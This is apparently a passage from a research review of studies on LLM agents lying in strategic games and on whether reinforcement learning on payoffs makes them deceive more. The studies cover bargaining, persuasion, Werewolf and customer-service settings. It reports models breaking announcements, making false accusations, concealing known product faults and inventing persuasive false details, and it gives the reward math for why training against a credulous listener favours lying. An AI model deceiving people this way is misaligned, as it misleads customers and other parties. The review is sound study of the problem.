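*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compares levels of conflict more directly, though it does not measure lying. Four small models played ten rounds of games that ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, where cooperation is always the better choice. When players could send a sentence before each move, cooperative choices became 18 to 23 percentage points more common in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate should have no effect.

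None of these results tests the prediction that talk is useless between pure opponents. Merrill and Srivastava's card game comes closest to a game between pure opponents, but they kept one honest and one deceptive run from each situation they used, so their sample can't show how often the models lied.

The prospect of gain has a clearer effect. In the one-shot games, the models told win-win lies 72.9 percent of the time when they had the chance, but told lies that benefited neither themselves nor the group only 19.3 percent of the time. However, those gains depend on the other players doing what they announced, just as adding the bias benefits the sender only if the receiver takes numbers literally. In this respect the models often behaved like Crawford's Liars.

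The evidence on whether the wording of instructions matters is mixed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told some senders to maximise their own payoff and others that honest communication was important, and this made a negligible difference to how much they revealed. At the smallest bias, nearly all the senders told that honesty was important still added the bias.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents shared a limited environment, could attack their neighbours and declared their next moves. They deceived one another without permission to lie, but did so more often with explicit permission, mainly through bluffs and diversions. They lied less when they could see the state of the shared environment. Permission may have had more effect than a general appeal to honesty because such an appeal is too vague to override a stated payoff, whereas a model given permission can infer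 that lying is an accepted move.

### Problems of measurement

The researchers identified lies in very different ways, so their percentages are not comparable. It is easy to detect when an agent's action doesn't match the announcement, but the agent hasn't lied in Sobel's sense if it changed its mind after speaking or if somebody else wrote the announcement.

Merrill and Srivastava took their labels from the hidden facts of each game, which avoids relying on a judge's opinion. This works well for a false claim about a card. But in one of their tasks, a guide who can see a whole maze directs someone who can't, and any step off the shortest route counts as deception, even though a small model may have misread the maze.

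Model judges introduce errors of their own. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of negotiators, some of which were copies of itself. It also gave each conversation a single score, so an average near 1 could come from steady evasion or from a mixture of outright lies and silence. One example in the study of assigned promises records that a model promised to catch no fish and then caught five, but the accompanying explanation concludes that catching none is best. The researchers took the most common answer from five runs as the model's decision, so the explanation may have come from a run that chose differently.

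An error in simple software can reverse a result, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues found. Their program for interpreting messages at first read "Interval 7" as the number 7. When GPT-5.5 had the hint and a bias of 0.01, it stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program scored those messages as nearly uninformative. The researchers then added a direct check of the intervals named in each message.

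The prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour the researchers were looking for. In both studies of promises, models were instructed to make "a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". In the repeated games, each agent had to plan its action and its announcement separately, which draws attention to the possibility of a difference between them. Pham's prompt described Maya as a blogger criticised for recommending her sponsors, so a model that recommended Coco may have been playing the character it was given.

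A model may also recognise such a game as a test or an exercise and treat a false announcement as a legitimate move, like a bluff in poker. It might then lie more than it would to a real customer. But if it suspects that someone is testing its honesty, it might lie less. These rates can't show which effect is stronger.

Another difficulty is that small models may not respond to the payoffs at all. In Lorè and colleagues' games without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between its two moves in more than 90 percent of its runs, even in Harmony, where one move is always better.

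Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the rates differ too much between models to carry over to their successors. Under the same rules and prompt, Llama 4 Maverick broke 88 percent of its announcements about the common fund, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke 20 percent. Further training can also change a model's honesty, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a smaller model to bargain for profit.

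## Does training on game payoffs make language models lie more?

The models in the previous section were not trained on the games they played. To train a model on a game, researchers let it play many times, score each result, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to say what it said in its higher-scoring games. This kind of reinforcement learning favours lies only if they score better than the truth.

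In the earlier guessing game with two colours, the sender wins if the receiver guesses wrong. Suppose a model plays the sender, gets 1 point for each win and lies with probability *q*. Its average reward is

*q* × (reward for a lie) + (1 − *q*) × (reward for the truth)

If *q* depends on one adjustable number θ through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the average reward rises with θ at the rate

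*q*(1 − *q*) × (reward for a lie − reward for the truth)

The simplest training methods change θ in proportion to this rate, so they push the model towards lying if the reward gap (the difference in brackets) is positive and towards honesty if it is negative. If the gap is zero, they do neither.

The gap between the payoffs of lying and telling the truth depends on the receiver. If he believes the message with probability *c* and otherwise guesses the other colour, a lie earns *c* and the truth earns 1 − *c*.

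| Receiver | Reward for a lie | Reward for the truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 80% of messages | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Ignores messages and guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Believes 30% of messages | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

If the receiver stops listening when the model is lying 90 percent of the time, lying and telling the truth earn the same payoff. Training on payoffs then doesn't push the model to lie less, so its useless lies can continue.

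When the receiver has two choices, the sender's gain from lying equals how much the lie shifts his choice multiplied by what that shift is worth to her. More conflict between their interests makes the shift worth more to her, but in equilibrium it also makes the receiver less willing to listen, so the lie shifts his choice less. If he can't learn, conflict doesn't make him listen less, and she gains most from lying when their interests are completely opposed.

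### Fixed, adapting and self-play listeners

If the receiver always believes 80 percent of messages, the model wins 80 percent of its games when it lies and 20 percent when it tells the truth. This gap of 0.6 stays the same throughout training, so the model ends up lying every time.

If the receiver also trains and learns at the same speed, lying and trust rise and fall in turn, as they did when populations of senders and receivers played this game. Over a full cycle, a lie earns no more than the truth. But if researchers stopped training when lying was near its peak, the model would lie most of the time.

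In self-play, the listener is a copy of the model and learns from the same games. In zero-sum games, this should stop lies from benefiting the speaker for long, but only if the model learns to listen as quickly as it learns to speak. Otherwise, the speaker in effect faces a fixed, credulous listener. The listener also hears only the model's own lies, so it may not learn to resist lies from other speakers.

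When training begins, a language model already uses words that people and other language models tend to take literally. In the colour game, *c* would therefore start well above one half, and lying would raise the liar's payoff early in training even though the players are pure opponents. Liars could exploit Crawford's Believers in the same way.

A model that starts out honest is slower to discover this. At a lying rate of 1 percent, *q*(1 − *q*) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a rate of 50 percent, so the same gap changes θ about 25 times more slowly. Researchers also usually penalize a model for drifting from its starting behaviour. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities have moved, training against a fixed listener eventually leads to

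odds of lying = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

With a gap of 0.6, a model that starts out lying 1 percent of the time would end up lying 17 percent of the time if β were 0.2 and 80 percent of the time if β were 0.1. The hidden-role study below used a β of 0.02 and the bargaining study used 0.001, and either value would barely restrain this model.

Real training is less precise in two ways. Many methods rescale rewards within each group of attempts at the same game, so a small but consistent advantage can have as much effect as a large one. They also usually reward a whole message or conversation, so a false detail can become more common because it appeared in a message that was rewarded for other reasons.

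### Bargainers rewarded for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to bargain over groceries with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model's reward was its share of the gain from the trade, or zero if there was no deal. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways.

They first trained one side while keeping the other fixed. The trained side knew both price limits, while its opponent knew only a range for the trained side's limit. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 percent of the available gain, and their honesty score fell by 0.35 on the 0-to-4 scale. Trained sellers raised the price by 35 percent of the gain with GRPO and 47 percent with CISPO, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 and 0.72, respectively.

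The CISPO sellers pushed the average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. The buyer's average payoff fell from 63 percent of the gain to −3 percent. The sellers' deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, so their own average payoff rose by only 18 percent of the gain.

The researchers also trained a single model to play both sides against itself. The table compares how much honesty changed under the two kinds of training. In every case the trained agent faced an untrained opponent, and neither side knew the other's limit.

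| Trained agent | Trained against a fixed opponent | Trained in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, GRPO | −0.74 | −0.17 |
| Seller, CISPO | −0.85 | −0.32 |
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.22 | +0.06 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The smaller changes in self-play fit the idea that lying is less rewarding when the listener can learn. But they could also be due to the self-play model having to learn both roles under four information conditions, while each of the other models learned one role under one condition.

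The listeners also didn't adapt as we would expect from the colour game. When two copies of the self-play model played each other, the seller was less honest than before training, by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, but the buyer was more credulous, by about 0.15. Prices in most conditions moved in the seller's favour, so the model seems to have learned faster as a seller than as a buyer.

Self-play also reduced the total gain from trade, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The study's main text reports a loss of up to 14 percent of the available gain, but its appendix gives that figure for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and 8 percent for two copies of the trained model negotiating with each other.

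The self-play model's messages stayed bland while its offers became more aggressive. In one example, the buyer could pay at most $6.17 for a bag of salt and the seller could accept $4.52. The trained seller opened with "I'm looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The deal closed at $6.50, a loss for the buyer. Before training, the seller had sent a very similar message but asked for $5.50.

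The judge, GPT-5.2, scored the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, the score for an outright lie about its minimum price. Yet the trained seller doesn't mention its minimum in its opening message. Unless it lied in the second round, the judge seems to have treated a high asking price as dishonesty. In the buyer experiments, some of the untrained sellers' honesty scores also fell by about 0.1, so an agent's score can change that much even when the agent isn't trained.

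The evidence that training produced tougher bargainers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produced more lies. The drops in honesty are too large and consistent to dismiss, but they were measured in one small model by one model judge. Their size also depended on how the researchers converted profits into training signals. The CISPO buyers' honesty fell by 0.36 when the researchers ranked the results within each group of attempts, but by only 0.18 without the ranking.

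### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used a fixed listener, an audience that never learns from being misled. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

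The table shows the results of the second method. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for claims that misrepresented the source material. The last column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained version exceeded 50 percent.

| Task and model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
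| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 5.9 points |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 3.0 points |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.9 points |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.5 points |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |

The study's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Five of the six rates rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, but most messages contained no misrepresentation before or after training.

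The extra false claims can't account for most of the improvement. Even if Qwen's additional misleading posts had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added at most 1.6 points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5. The same calculation for Llama's sales pitches accounts for less than 0.2 of the 5.9-point gain. Some of the false details may have been a by-product of a more persuasive style.

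El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers, but it doesn't show that its false claims were the reason.

It is also unclear whether the models were lying. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing killed 80 people when the source gave the toll as at least 78. A small model can invent such details without representing them as true or false, so they may not be lies in Sobel's sense.

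The effect can be much larger when the agent can gain from actions its rater never sees. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training for task success under these conditions drove deception rates to nearly 100 percent.

Competition can have a similar effect without changing a model's weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models bid for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions based on the result. The client saw only the bidders' public statements and could not check their actual abilities. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12 to 56 percent this way, and its bids contained more false claims. But even before the rewriting, the six models tested had deceived the client in at least 84 percent of single-round bids, whether or not the rules allowed it.

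### Learning to play on a hidden team

Hidden-role games reward one team for deceiving and the other for detecting the deception. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two similar games. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won, then trained on whether its own team won or lost. It played as one player, with frozen earlier copies of itself as teammates and a fixed model, Gemma 3 27B, as the opposing team.

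The first three rows below show the share of the hidden team's speeches that contained each kind of statement. The win rates cover the three training games and three others.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a game fact it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
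| Feigns agreement, praise or reassurance | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Hidden team's wins against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Hidden team's wins against an unfamiliar model | 27% | 38% | 38% | 36% |

According to the study, training changed how the hidden team deceived rather than how much. False accusations replaced false statements that other players could check against the game record. By Sobel's definition, an accusation is also a lie if the speaker knows the accused is innocent. A checkable lie is more likely to fail and make the liar lose votes, so it makes sense that training on wins favoured accusations that nobody could disprove.

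Training on wins and losses raised the hidden team's win rate against Gemma from 52 to 74 percent, but did not raise it against a model the team hadn't trained against. The hidden team seems to have learned what fooled Gemma in particular. The larger team's improvement did carry over to the new opponent. Between the 180th and 240th updates, false accusations became even more common while the hidden team won less often, so making more of them did not reliably help.

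The same training made players more honest in roles where honesty is an advantage. After 180 updates, Seers in Werewolf announced their findings in 63 percent of their speeches, up from 35 percent after imitation alone.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game based on Among Us in which trained crewmates sometimes lied, even though they were on the honest team. The training rewarded messages for influencing other players, so a crewmate could earn reward by exaggerating what a real impostor had done if this persuaded the others to vote correctly.

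Training on hidden-role games also affected how Qwen3-4B behaved outside them. The researchers tested it on 290 conversations in which an assistant had a reason to conceal bad news, such as a known fault in a product. Outright falsehoods fell from 47 percent of conversations after imitation training to 31 percent after 240 updates, but concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly, so counting only falsehoods would have wrongly suggested that the model had become more honest.

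The study also included self-play training, but after about 90 updates that model began producing text until it hit the length limit. The study reports how often the model won before this happened, but not how often it lied.

### When training rewards honesty

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training could make models less deceptive. It used four tasks, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. When the speakers were not told to deceive, a model judge rated about 26 percent of their turns across the four tasks as deceptive.

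For training, they used a measure called belief misalignment, which is how far the listener's beliefs move away from the truth during the conversation. Another model estimates those beliefs before and after. This resembles Sobel's definition of deception, except that Sobel compares the listener's beliefs with those that another message would have produced. Belief misalignment matched people's ratings of deception better than the other four measures tested, with a correlation of 0.79.

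The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task. The researchers rescaled the misalignment score to run from 0 to 1, so it is not a percentage of deceptive statements.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
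| Trained to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training against misalignment reduced the misalignment score by 77.6 percent compared with the standard instruction-trained model. Task reward also fell, to 0.40, but it fell to the same level in the model trained only for reward, so the loss may have come from the training process rather than from honesty. Because the reward-only model's reward fell, we can't use it to judge whether successful training on the task would have increased deception.

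*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in lying from training on a company's interests. In the study, a customer service agent could save its company money by denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the agent a neutral question to check that it knew what the customer was owed. They scored the conversation for lies only if the agent answered correctly, which rules out ignorance better than the other studies here do.

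None of the rewards that favoured the company significantly raised the lying rate, while training towards honesty significantly lowered it. Training that graded the agent on its deception did not make it lie more when it had an incentive to, but in control conversations without that incentive, its lies succeeded more often. Customers in this study could look up the company's policy, which may have kept the gain from lying small.

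### One negotiation with three levels of conflict

These studies differ in their games, models, listeners and definitions of deception, so comparing their results can't show how conflict itself affects lying. An older paper, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), is the closest attempt to isolate that effect. It trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls, and each knows only their own values for the items. If their final proposals don't match, both get nothing.

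If the items a player receives are worth *X* to her and the other player's are worth *Y* to him, her reward is

*X* + λ*Y*

and his is *Y* + λ*X*. Setting λ to 1 gives both players the same reward, 0 makes each care only about their own items, and −1 makes the game zero-sum. The researchers could therefore change the conflict while leaving the items and the rules of conversation alone.

In each of ten rounds of training, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned from the dialogues that scored above average. GPT-4 checked the messages and proposals for lies about an item's value, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The combined rate of these inconsistencies fell from 24 to 4 percent when the players shared a reward, and from 27 to 6 percent when each was rewarded only for its own items.

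That is some evidence that self-interested training needn't increase lying, though earlier work on the same game found that self-play did increase it. But the measure combines lies with mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes at first. It reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 percent of games before training, compared with 96.4 percent afterwards in the version where each player cared only about their own items. Most of its improvement came from learning to complete the game, so the drop in mistakes could have hidden an increase in deliberate lies.

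Liao and colleagues did not report the inconsistency rate for the zero-sum version, where training failed. Few games gave the model a positive score to learn from, because either player could avoid a loss by refusing to agree. The researchers also had to include agreements worth zero in the training data. The model then learned to propose the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it should receive itself. Two copies of the model could reach agreements this way, but this didn't work against GPT-4, and about 95 percent of preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

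So none of these experiments varies only the degree of conflict while measuring how often a model lies. Researchers could run such a test in Liao and colleagues' game by training a more capable model at several values of λ and comparing every claim about an item's value with the speaker's real value. They would need to run it with a fixed listener and again with one who also learns, because greater conflict could raise the payoff from lying to a fixed listener but lower the payoff from lying to one who learns.
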